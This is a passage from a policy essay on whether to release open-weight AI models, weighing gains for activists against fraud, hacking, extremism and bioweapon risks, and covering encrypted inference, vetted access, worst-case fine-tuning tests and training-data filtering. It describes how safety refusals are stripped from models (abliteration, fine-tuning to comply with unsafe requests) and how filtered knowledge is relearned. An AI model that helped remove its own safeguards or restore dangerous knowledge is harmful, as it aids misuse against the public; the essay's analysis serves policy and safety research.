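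The simulated networks had no one defending them, so the results overstate what a model could do against a well-run company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

AISI didn't test unfiltered versions. Removing refusals doesn't add to a model's abilities, so an unfiltered GLM-5.2 is probably about as far behind closed models as the original is. But a criminal can't make full use of a closed model if it refuses his requests or gets him reported. The gap that matters to him is between the open model and what he can get the closed one to do, and it may be much smaller than four months.

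The gap also matters more when closed models improve quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched those two between August and November, but AISI warned that its results could not predict this. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December two closed models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network. On the July estimate, people could download a model that does the same by the middle of 2027.

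### Fraud and extremism

The evidence linking fraud to unfiltered models is mostly anecdotal, such as the forum user who wanted help with scam calls. Fraudsters rarely need an unfiltered model, because a model can refuse only if the request reveals its purpose, and a fraudster can ask for a message about a late delivery in the same words a courier would use. With an unfiltered model, he doesn't have to hide what he is doing, and if he runs it locally, no provider can close his account. But if a hosted model already writes his messages, neither advantage would help him cheat many more people.

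The extremist case is more alarming but even less certain. NPR reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a counterterrorism nonprofit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. Nobody has shown that the claim was true, that the AI's answers were right, or that the person tried to act on them. The person might have found the same information without AI, and hosted chatbots built to refuse harmful requests have also helped people plan mass violence.

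In April, NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, showed members of the US House of Representatives abliterated models, which have been altered so that they rarely refuse requests. Andy Ogles, one of the members who attended, called the demonstration frightening. Such a demonstration shows that a model will answer, but establishing how much risk the model adds also requires checking whether the answer is correct and whether a person could have found it without the model.

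NCITE's Samuel Hunter worries more about encouragement than information. Some abliterated models respond to a bomb plot with cheerful praise, and Hunter fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. This could add to existing risks, because a chatbot can praise its user and reply at any hour, which a bomb manual can't. But showing that it does would take evidence from people who were actually drawn towards violence. Parents have also accused ordinary chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves, so the problem isn't limited to unfiltered models.

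### Biological weapons

No one has publicly traced a biological attack to an AI model. The concern is that AI could supply the expertise that earlier terrorists lacked. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, which sets out ways for the US government to restrict open-weight models, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo. The Japanese cult had money and motivation, but its 1993 attempt to use anthrax as a weapon failed partly because it chose the wrong strain.

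Researchers test for this danger with uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without a model's help. According to The Counterfactual, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.53, and the company tightened its safeguards. In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory procedures.

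Both results are about closed models, and neither shows that a beginner could make a weapon. A person who scores two and a half times as high on a test may still fail at every practical step. The Counterfactual accepts that good test scores have not yet turned into reliable guidance through the whole process. It also describes two illegal laboratories in California and Nevada, one of which held thousands of vials of biological material, but doesn't connect either to AI. The laboratories suggest that some people can get dangerous materials, which would make lack of knowledge a more important barrier.

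There is less evidence on open weights. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained one to make it as capable in biology as possible, and reported that it still fell short of o3. That is reassuring only about models of that generation. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months in general ability, so the best of them must have passed o3's overall level some time ago. They may still be weaker in biology if their developers left dangerous material out of the training data, which early research suggests can help. AISI's hacking results can't be used to judge their ability in biology, because AISI says the results don't apply to other abilities.

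Refusals matter more for deadly pathogens than for hacking or fraud. A request for help with a pathogen is much easier to recognise than a request for a delivery message that a scammer could use, and few people have an innocent reason to make it. A hosted model can refuse the request, and the company can investigate the user. Someone who removes the refusals from a local copy escapes both safeguards. If an open-weight model ever gives beginners the expertise they lack, the danger will therefore come from its unfiltered version.

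Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. They cited a broad expert consensus that future models would probably help people with average expertise to create pathogens and automate cyberattacks. The predicted cyberattacks came about a year later, but they don't confirm the prediction about pathogens, because an attacker can test code in seconds and try again, while laboratory work is slow and takes physical skill. However, defenders could learn from many small cyberattacks, and a successful biological attack might come without such warning.

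## How can the gains and harms be weighed when they fall on different people?

Tor appears to have many more harmless users than harmful ones, but it could still do more harm than good if the average harmful user does enough damage. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson report in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* that 6.7% of Tor users connect to onion services in the average country on an average day. If all of them do harm and all other users benefit, the harm equals the benefit when the average harmful user does about 13.9 times (0.933/0.067) as much harm as the average other user gets in benefit.

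| Countries | Share on onion services | Break-even ratio if all other users benefit | Break-even ratio if one in ten of them benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.7% | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| Free | 7.8% | 11.8 | 1.2 |
| Not free | 4.8% | 19.8 | 2.0 |

The ratio of 13.9 overstates Tor's benefits because it counts everyone outside the onion services as a beneficiary. Wells, in *Who commits crime on Tor?*, quotes Jardine as saying that most people seem to use Tor as "a hyper-private version of Chrome or Firefox". These users are harmless, but many would lose little by going back to ordinary Chrome or Firefox. If only one in ten of the supposed beneficiaries gains anything that matters, total harm equals total gain when each offender does just 1.4 times as much harm as a real beneficiary gains.

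Some offenders do far more than that. In Diplomat's *The Internet's dirty secret*, Hampson and Jardine describe Playpen, a child abuse site with a reported 215,000 members that the FBI took down. It would take the benefit to a great many newspaper readers to offset the harm done by whoever ran it.

The ratio is also unfair to Tor because it counts an activist who blogs on an onion service as an offender. It doesn't account for what people would do without Tor, either. Tor adds less harm than the ratio implies when a drug buyer would otherwise have bought from a street dealer, and less benefit when a reader has a good VPN.

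### A fuller sum

A better calculation counts only the people for whom the tool makes a difference, and includes the small chance of a disaster:

net benefit = (activists × share with no alternative × average gain) − (offenders × share with no alternative × average harm) − (added chance of a disaster × its cost)

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the sum works for the release of an AI model. One unit is the benefit an average activist with no alternative gets from the model in a year.

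| Part of the sum | Invented inputs | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Activists' gains | 100,000 × 0.3 × 1 | +30,000 |
| Offenders' harm | 20,000 × 0.1 × 10 | −20,000 |
| Disaster | 1/10,000 × 200 million | −20,000 |
| Net | | −10,000 |

With these numbers, the release does more harm than good. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 20,000 instead, the net effect is zero. A few years of observation would not show which of the two chances is right. Other inputs matter just as much. If 50% of the activists had no alternative, rather than 30%, their gains would rise to 50,000, and the release would have a net benefit of 10,000 even with the higher chance of disaster.

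Averages can also hide most of the harm. Suppose 18,000 of the 20,000 offenders are fraudsters who do 1 unit of harm each and could all manage without the model. The other 2,000 make sexual abuse imagery, do 91 units of harm each, and could not manage without it. The share with no alternative is still 0.1 and the average harm is still 10, so the calculation still gives 20,000, but the release actually adds 2,000 × 91, or 182,000, units of harm. An analyst therefore has to do the calculation separately for each group of offenders. Each type of model also needs its own calculation, because people who make abuse imagery use image models, while an activist writing a leaflet uses a language model.

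The sum also leaves out everyone who is neither an activist nor an offender. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four broad benefits of open weights: outside scrutiny of models, research, wider adoption and innovation, and a wider spread of power. Most people download models for work, so these benefits could easily exceed the activists' gains. The framework cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) as stating that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. But the report says this about models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and adds that the answer depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The framework is about the most capable open models, so the claim may not apply to them.

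### How much of this can anyone measure?

Nobody has counted the activists or the offenders who use open models. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, notes little empirical research on why people choose open models. The average gain is no better known, because the best evidence about activists is the projects they built and the impressions of their trainers.

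There is more evidence about alternatives. Most activists with a working connection can use an encrypted service, which suggests that 0.3 is too high for ordinary times, though it is too low for a shutdown, when a model on an activist's own machine may be the only one she can use. Fraudsters can usually use a hosted model instead, and many hackers could buy stolen access, but people who make abuse imagery of a particular child often depend on open image models.

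Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around this question of alternatives. If a developer withholds an AI model, each group gets an adequate substitute at some random time, perhaps by stealing the weights, buying access through a go-between or downloading a foreign competitor. The chance that a member of the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. A release therefore adds

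usefulness of the AI model × e^(−λt)

to what the average member of the group can do at that date.

In the baseline case, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes for a withheld AI model at a rate of 0.95 a year, and people who defend computer systems at 0.70. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so withholding the model would hold back a larger share of the defenders. These rates are assumptions, and Commey's defenders are not dissidents, but the same reasoning applies to dissidents because a state-backed hacking group will probably find another model sooner than a Togolese activist will.

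This does not settle the case for release, because Commey adds a third group: opportunistic offenders, such as boys who fake a classmate's picture or amateurs who try hacking because it has become easy. They won't steal weights or train a model, so their λ is close to zero and a release gives them nearly its full usefulness. The case for withholding depends largely on whether one worries more about them or about professionals.

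Commey uses a model to compare four policies, ranging from hosted access to publishing weights with few restrictions. Each policy comes out best for some input values, and how often it does so depends strongly on the ranges Commey allows. The model is useful for identifying what a developer would need to find out, but it can't supply that information.

The chance of a disaster is the hardest input to estimate. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

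*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only epidemics started by a lone attacker. It estimates that the annual risk of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI let many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. That increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

Both estimates cover AI in general, including closed models, and don't show how much of the increase would come from one open release. A release would add the invented chance of 1 in 10,000 if it caused 1/120 of the experts' increase of 1.2 percentage points. The worked sum breaks even if the share is 1/240, and nobody has a method precise enough to tell those two shares apart.

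The harm from the disaster is just as uncertain. If it kills 100,000 people, the figure of 200 million units treats each death as equal to the gains of 2,000 activists. If it kills 1.4 million and each death has the same weight, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the disaster is an expected harm of 280,000 units, more than nine times what the activists gain. A model that gives beginners any real help with a pathogen would therefore be very hard to justify by its value to activists. If a model gives them no such help, the expected harm from a disaster is close to zero, and the activists' gains mainly have to be weighed against the harm from crime.

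### What carries over from Tor and VPNs?

Tor and VPNs carry information that already exists, while an AI model also supplies skill. This is one reason to doubt that open-weight models will do more good than harm, even if Tor has. The Human Rights Foundation says this skill lets people without technical training build for $10 or $100 what used to cost $10,000 or $100,000. It expects activists to gain more than dictators, who already employ PR companies and investigators.

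The foundation's argument that AI helps those who start with least also applies to crime. An organised gang already has programmers, so a model adds little to what it can do, while an opportunistic amateur working alone may gain a great deal.

Tor users also hide among each other, so if slow connections drive some of them away, the rest become less anonymous, as *A Traffic Splitting Algorithm for Load Balancing in Tor* explains. A man who shops on Amazon through Tor gains little himself, but he makes dissidents harder to pick out. The break-even ratio of 13.9 is therefore less unreasonable than it looked, because even people who gain little from Tor help others by using it.

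A downloaded model is just as private with one user as with a million, so a developer could give it to only a small group of activists without reducing their privacy. This would not work for Tor, which relies on having many users to keep each one anonymous.

The two also differ in what people can do after a mistake. The Tor Project can still change its software, police can infiltrate a site, and a company that hosts a model can withdraw it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that none of these remedies exists once the weights are public, so the developer can rely only on the decisions it makes before release.

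The added harm from a release can be temporary even though the weights are permanent. If other developers publish equally capable models six months later, the release gave offenders the ability six months sooner than they would otherwise have had it. The permanence of weights matters most for the first model that makes something dangerous easy, and much less for the tenth model that can write a phishing email.

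The last difference is that models improve. Tor hides a website about as well as it did ten years ago and is no better at helping anyone commit a crime. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best open and closed models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Two decades without a catastrophe on Tor are therefore weak evidence about the next generation of open models.

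The Human Rights Foundation says the latest open-weight models are all any activist needs today, and that the newest frontier models don't necessarily make agents much better. If that is right, activists already have most of what open weights can give them, while the possible harm keeps growing. The claim supports keeping today's models available but weakens the case for publishing much stronger ones. If better models would also help activists more, the balance between benefit and harm might stay steady.

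### Mill and the sale of poisons

John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher, held that society may interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. In *On Liberty* (1859) he adds that harm does not always justify interference, and gives the sale of poison as an example. The state would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but people also buy it for innocent purposes, and a ban stops them as well as the murderers. Mill was wary of crime prevention in general, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier and a government can use that as an excuse to restrict it.

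Mill proposed a register in which the seller of a poison would record the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose. An honest buyer would lose little, while a poisoner would know the police could trace the sale. Mill rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would make poison expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get.

A register of people who download AI models would be much more dangerous than a register of people who buy arsenic. Unlike the honest buyer in Mill's example, a dissident has reason to fear the police, and a leaked list of everyone in Tehran who downloaded an unfiltered model could send people to prison. The register would also miss every copy that one person gave another. Without a register, Mill's approach leaves only punishment after the crime, which would do little for the victims if the crime caused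 an epidemic.

Mill's reasoning is still useful without the register, because it depends on how much innocent use a thing has. Almost everything a language model does has innocent uses, but detailed help with making a virus more deadly has very few, and the biologists who need it can identify themselves to a company. That is close to Mill's case of a poison with no use except murder. He could consistently support removing this ability from a model and leaving the others alone. Moore and Rid argue similarly in *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet* that the harms of Tor's onion services may outweigh their benefits. Someone can accept that and still think the rest of Tor is worth having.

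### Is doing nothing a choice too?

Hampson and Jardine give the "Dark Web dilemma" a second meaning, which is that keeping Tor running and shutting it down would both cause harm. A government that closed Tor to protect children would expose dissidents, so it could not claim to have avoided doing harm. Hampson and Jardine conclude that the best option is for police to go onto the network themselves.

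The dilemma is less symmetrical for a new AI model than for Tor. Shutting down Tor would take away something dissidents rely on today, but a developer that doesn't publish a model takes nothing away from anyone, and publishing it would give offenders a new tool. Many people think the duty not to supply a dangerous tool is stronger than the duty to supply a helpful one, and the dilemma doesn't account for that difference.

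Activists could answer that they will fall behind if their own tools don't improve, because their governments will keep getting better AI whatever happens to open weights. That is a fair point about police surveillance, but it would be more convincing if activists were short of good models, and the Human Rights Foundation says they aren't. The dilemma applies fully to any attempt to take existing open models off the internet, because that would remove tools activists already use.

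### Who has to prove their case?

With so many unknown inputs, the answer often depends on who has to prove what. Kaye (2015), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, puts the burden on governments that want to restrict a tool. Kaye was the UN's expert on freedom of expression, and the report covers encryption and tools for anonymity such as Tor and VPNs. It applies a three-part test from human rights law:

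1. The restriction must have a basis in law that is precise and public, and that does not give officials unlimited discretion.
2. It must serve one of a few legitimate aims, such as national security or protecting other people's rights.
3. It must be necessary and proportionate. "Necessary" means more than useful or desirable, and the government must use the least intrusive measure that would work.

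The burden on a government becomes very high when a restriction affects many people who pose no threat. Kaye thinks that measures affecting huge numbers of people without assessing individual cases would almost certainly fail to meet it. The government also has to show that less intrusive methods are unavailable or have failed, and Kaye notes that police already have many such methods, including wiretaps and location tracking. Kaye found that governments seldom gave evidence that restrictions on encryption were necessary, and that they often proposed restrictions after terrorist attacks in which nobody alleged that the attackers had used encryption.

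Another argument in Kaye's report could apply to local AI models. Human rights law lets states restrict what people express if the restriction meets the test, but it does not let them interfere with the opinions people hold. Kaye extends this protection to forming opinions, since people who fear surveillance may avoid looking things up. Someone who privately asks a model whether her government is lying is forming an opinion. A law requiring every model to report its users' questions would be hard to reconcile with the right to form opinions, whatever crimes it prevented.

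The best objection is that encryption and AI weights call for different kinds of decision. A judge can order a suspect to decrypt particular messages and leave everyone else's alone. The decision to release a model's weights covers all users and is made before anyone knows who they are. If every restriction had to be decided case by case, a government could never stop the release of any model, however dangerous.

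Kaye's test, however, accepts that a high risk to a critical interest may justify limited restrictions, and that states have a duty to protect life. A government might therefore be able to delay a model that had demonstrably helped beginners work with pathogens, if it published its evidence and no milder measure would work. It would struggle to justify restricting a model because fraudsters use it, since they could write their messages without it and the restriction would achieve little.

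For most models, governments would also struggle to find the evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Under Kaye's test, that uncertainty counts against a restriction. The test binds governments rather than companies. Kaye says companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, but doesn't claim they must publish everything they make.

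### When is it better to wait?

Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing it openly, because nobody can undo a release. Under this precautionary approach, the same lack of evidence counts against release.

A small change to the worked sum shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose the chance of a disaster is either zero or 1 in 10,000, and both are equally likely. The average is 1 in 20,000, so releasing the model now has an expected value of zero. The release is worth 10,000 units a year if the chance is zero, and does 10,000 units of net harm a year if it is 1 in 10,000. If a year of testing would reveal which is true, the developer should wait. It can then publish the model only if the chance is zero, which is worth 5,000 units a year on average after that. A company that could withdraw the model would not need to wait, because it could release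 now and correct the mistake later.

Waiting has no such value if the tests could not change the decision. If the worst plausible chance is 1 in 20,000, the release at worst breaks even, and delaying it by a year only deprives activists of a year of benefits. Waiting is also pointless if no test would settle the matter, or if a competitor is about to release an equally capable model. Precaution is therefore a reason to delay particular models for a stated purpose, but not a good reason to withhold all models indefinitely.

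Critics reply that withholding models can also cause a disaster. Stanley argues that open research makes it less likely that one company or country will dominate AI and use it against ordinary people. An entrenched dictatorship may be as hard to reverse as a leaked model. Commey's formula also allows for one-time losses under hosted access, for example if a government takes control of the company or the service fails for everyone at once. Commey's baseline assumes these losses are zero, and a larger number could reverse the result.

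This is a good argument against never publishing weights, but a weaker one against delaying publication. If one company held back one model for a year, the delay would be unlikely to decide whether AI becomes a tool of tyranny, especially when good open models already exist. But a single release might be enough to start an epidemic if it was the first to give beginners the skills they lacked. Such an epidemic could also hurt activists politically. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that reducing the risks of open weights also protects their benefits by avoiding a backlash. After a catastrophe, governments would be unlikely to distinguish carefully between the model responsible and the one an activist uses to translate documents.

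### Should people in free countries pay for freedom elsewhere?

Lindner points out that Tor's harms seem to fall more on free countries and its benefits more on repressive ones. According to Wells, the study of Tor's users does not settle whether those harms are worth accepting for the sake of other people's political rights.

In the IMF's *Intended to protect dissidents, it has also cloaked illegal activity* (2019), Kumar and Rosenbach write that efforts to protect dissidents must not end up helping people who abuse children or sell weapons and drugs. Taken literally, this would rule out telephones and cash. They also ask regulators to walk a "fine line" between protecting liberal principles and stopping the worst crimes, which is more reasonable, but they don't say where the line is.

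The case for accepting some harm starts from the right to seek and share information, which the main treaty on civil and political rights protects "regardless of frontiers", as Kaye points out. A Briton who thinks an Iranian has this right can't consistently treat her interests as worthless because she lives in Iran.

But the treaty only forbids governments to block information. It does not require them to provide tools whose misuse harms their own citizens. Most people also think that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. Suppose that, in the version of the worked sum that comes to zero, the government counts an activist's gain at half weight because she lives abroad, and all the harm falls at home. The net becomes −15,000. The decision then depends on how much weight foreigners should get, which no study of AI can settle.

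The objection is much stronger in the case of a child in a free country whose abuser shares pictures of her. She gains nothing from an activist's freedom and never agreed to be harmed for it. Adding up everyone's gains and losses would justify any amount of suffering for her if enough activists benefited a little, and many people reasonably think that some harms should not be traded in this way.

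With AI models, a developer can often avoid that trade by not releasing an image model that offenders could easily adapt for abuse. An activist who wants to plan, translate or write code would lose nothing important.

People in free countries who bear the remaining harms also benefit from open models, because they use them at work and outsiders can find flaws in them. Their governments can also reduce the harm, for example by helping hospitals and small companies fix the weaknesses that AI-assisted hackers exploit. Asking citizens to accept somewhat more fraud and hacking so that other people can speak freely therefore seems defensible, provided the benefit to activists is real and no less harmful way of helping them would work.

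Opinion polls don't show clear support for anonymity in repressive countries. Hampson and Jardine cite a survey in which 78% of people in India, China and Brazil wanted the Dark Web shut down, compared with 69% in Europe and 69% in the Middle East and Africa. They suggest that a long history of repression explains the lower figure in the Middle East and Africa, but Europe's figure was the same. Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster. Even if the answers were honest, majority opinion would not settle the matter, because free expression is meant to protect people whom the majority would silence.

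The division between free countries that are harmed and repressive ones that benefit fits Tor better than it fits the worst dangers of AI. A fraudster can call a victim in any country, and police in restrictive states can use open weights too. An epidemic would spread across borders within weeks and probably kill more people where hospitals are poor. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, its release would put an activist in Togo at risk too, and she might oppose it.

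## What can developers do between full release and no access?

A company that worries about publishing a model's weights can still give activists access by hosting the model on hardware that hides their requests, or by opening accounts for people it has checked. If it does publish weights, it can first test how much harm a criminal could do with them, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. It can also publish a weaker model and keep the strongest on its own servers. These options work best together, because each leaves activists without something they need or gives criminals something they want.

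### Encrypted inference

Ordinary encryption protects a request on its way to a server, but the server has to decrypt it before a model can process it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that anyone with privileged access to the machine can then read the request in memory. Encrypted inference prevents this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, where the processor encrypts the memory without exposing the keys to other software.

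Suppose an activist asks the encrypted service Maple AI to summarise a witness statement. The exchange works roughly like this:

1. The server loads the model and the program that runs it into the sealed environment. The processor computes a fingerprint of this software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
2. Her app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code Maple has published. If they differ, the app should send nothing. This check is called remote attestation.
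3. The app encrypts her request so that only the sealed environment can decrypt it.
4. The model answers inside the environment, which encrypts the answer before sending it back.

Some systems also send the encrypted request through a proxy. *How Confidential Computing Works*, by ksayid, describes a design in which the proxy's operator can see the user's internet address but not her request, and the AI service receives the request without her address.

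Attestation proves only that the server runs the published code, so someone still has to read that code and confirm that it keeps no logs. The app also has to be trustworthy, because it checks the attestation. The Human Rights Foundation reports that Maple now offers reproducible builds, which let a technically skilled person confirm that the app matches its public code. Few dissidents will do this themselves, but one skilled volunteer can do it for everyone who downloads the same copy.

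A company with a closed model also needs to keep anyone from copying the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers the confidentiality of both users' data and the model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains how one system can protect both. The developer checks that the environment is genuine before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and the user checks it before sending her data. Anthropic's paper describes a design rather than a service that activists can use.

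The user still has to trust the companies that make the chips. Bednar points out in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that breaking into a sealed environment takes either a security bug or active collusion, and that such bugs have occurred before. Some information also stays outside the sealed environment, including the usage data that the company's systems receive for billing, according to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*. Even without the text of her requests, an investigator could use the times and amounts of use to help link an account to her.

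Encrypted inference gives activists privacy, and it gives them uncensored political answers if the service runs a politically open model. It doesn't ensure that they can reach the service, because a state can block it or shut down the network.

Criminals get the same privacy. An operator who can't read requests can't notice that a customer is writing scam scripts, and has nothing to report to the police. But encryption doesn't remove the model's safety refusals. A customer can't train them away, because the weights are on the operator's server, although he may still find a prompt that gets around them. The operator can also run an automatic filter inside the sealed environment and publish its code, so that users can confirm that the filter blocks dangerous requests but doesn't report them. Billing data would reveal an account that sends thousands of requests an hour.

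These safeguards work only if the operator chooses to use them. Maple has offered an unfiltered DeepSeek model, which gives a criminal most of the benefits of running one locally without having to buy the hardware.

### Vetted access and the list of names

OpenAI and Anthropic already offer less restricted models to security specialists they approve. They could do the same for human-rights groups, offering free accounts and a version that helps organise lawful protests. Solaiman and colleagues note that free credits help researchers and developers with little money, but that malicious users can exploit them. To get access, a fraudster would have to pass the company's checks or buy an account from someone who had passed them.

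The greater danger is that the list of approved users could leak and put people in prison, just as a register of downloads could. To check that someone is a dissident, a company might collect her name, country and proof of her work. Cancelling her account after a leak wouldn't protect her. Vetting may also favour the wrong people, because an organiser with no website or formal group has little to show a company abroad, while a state agent can set up a convincing fake charity.

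Activists would be safer if the company never learned their names. It could give 1,000 access codes to an organisation that already knows them, and the organisation could hand out the codes without recording who received which. With a technique called a blind signature, the organisation can approve a code without seeing it, so nobody can later match the code to a person. If someone uses a code for fraud, the company can cancel it, but the organisation can't find out which of its contacts was responsible.

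Codes hide who the users are but not what they type, so a code should open an account on an encrypted service.

Changing the regional rules that shut out users in countries such as Iran and China would cost companies less. Where the law allows, a company could accept these users, or at least stop closing their accounts for using a VPN. State-backed hackers would also find it easier to sign up, but they can already buy access through resellers, so the current rules probably do more to keep out students than spies. A company that disagrees could lift the restriction only for people with an access code.

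Vetted access gives activists some use of a model, but only while their VPN works and the company and its government allow it. It does not by itself give them privacy. The company decides how politically open the model is and which refusals to relax.

### Testing how much harm a model could do

In 2025, developers of open-weight models usually estimated the danger by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of danger when anyone can remove the refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

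They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The hacking training made little difference, and the model failed every attack on a simulated network unless it received hints.

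OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company used these results to judge whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model fell short. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

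The test may have underestimated what a skilled attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used simple tools, and they didn't try putting back the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they also didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what people could already do.

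In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for judging risk against a shifting baseline and using its own internal framework without outside oversight. Outsiders helped with the measurements and commented on the study, but OpenAI alone decided whether the results were good enough. The shifting baseline is a more serious problem, because small increases in risk from successive releases can add up. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

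The critics also mention that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. That is weak evidence against the test, whose premise was that people would remove the refusals. Their point about competitors is stronger, because one company's caution achieves little if another soon publishes an equally dangerous model. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests.

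#### What did developers do in 2026?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it to be harmful before releasing it. The paper appeared before the releases of autumn 2026.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, it first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this is the company's own account.

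Meta published Muse Spark Open in October but kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Amazon published its Ergo model on 1 December. Nvidia and Mistral have also published large models, but there is little public evidence that either ran a test like OpenAI's.

Benchmark scores give a rough idea of what these releases added. Amazon (2026) compares models on difficult scientific computing tasks. China's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%, while Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.1% or less. If the models ranked the same way on dangerous biological skill, none of the four Western models would add much to what people can already do with Kimi. But scientific computing isn't laboratory work, and retraining could change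 the ranking, so these scores can't replace a worst-case test.

A tested release gives activists everything that other open weights do, including a model that works during an internet shutdown. Criminals can still remove the model's refusals, but the developer has some evidence of what they could do with it afterwards. The main drawback is that testing takes specialists and computing power, which a small developer may not have. Such a developer could reasonably test less if its model is much less capable than the open models people already have.

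### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

People can easily remove a model's refusals because the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. A model trained without text about making viruses deadlier can reveal much less about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights).

A program searched the training documents for terms such as "pathogen" and flagged any document with at least two of them. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. In another, a small AI classifier reviewed flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions related to biological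 weapons and about as well on other subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on scientific papers about the forbidden subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments). The best defences added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much.

This protection is useful but limited. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, so the need for computing power won't stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get, since the collection they used and its related tests cost over $200,000 to create. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt or that it finds online. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no model resisted an attack that combined retraining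 with supplied documents.

Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI halved the amount of some biological data used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology.

Later experiments suggest that better methods could make filtering more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model learned medicine about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computing power. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. Restoring that knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical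 text as after filtering alone.

Filtering worked better in larger models, but Rathi and Radford's largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Ergo has 1.1 trillion, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), about 600 times as many. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) warns that slow relearning doesn't prove that filtering caused the resistance, because the way a model stores its weights can also affect how fast it relearns.

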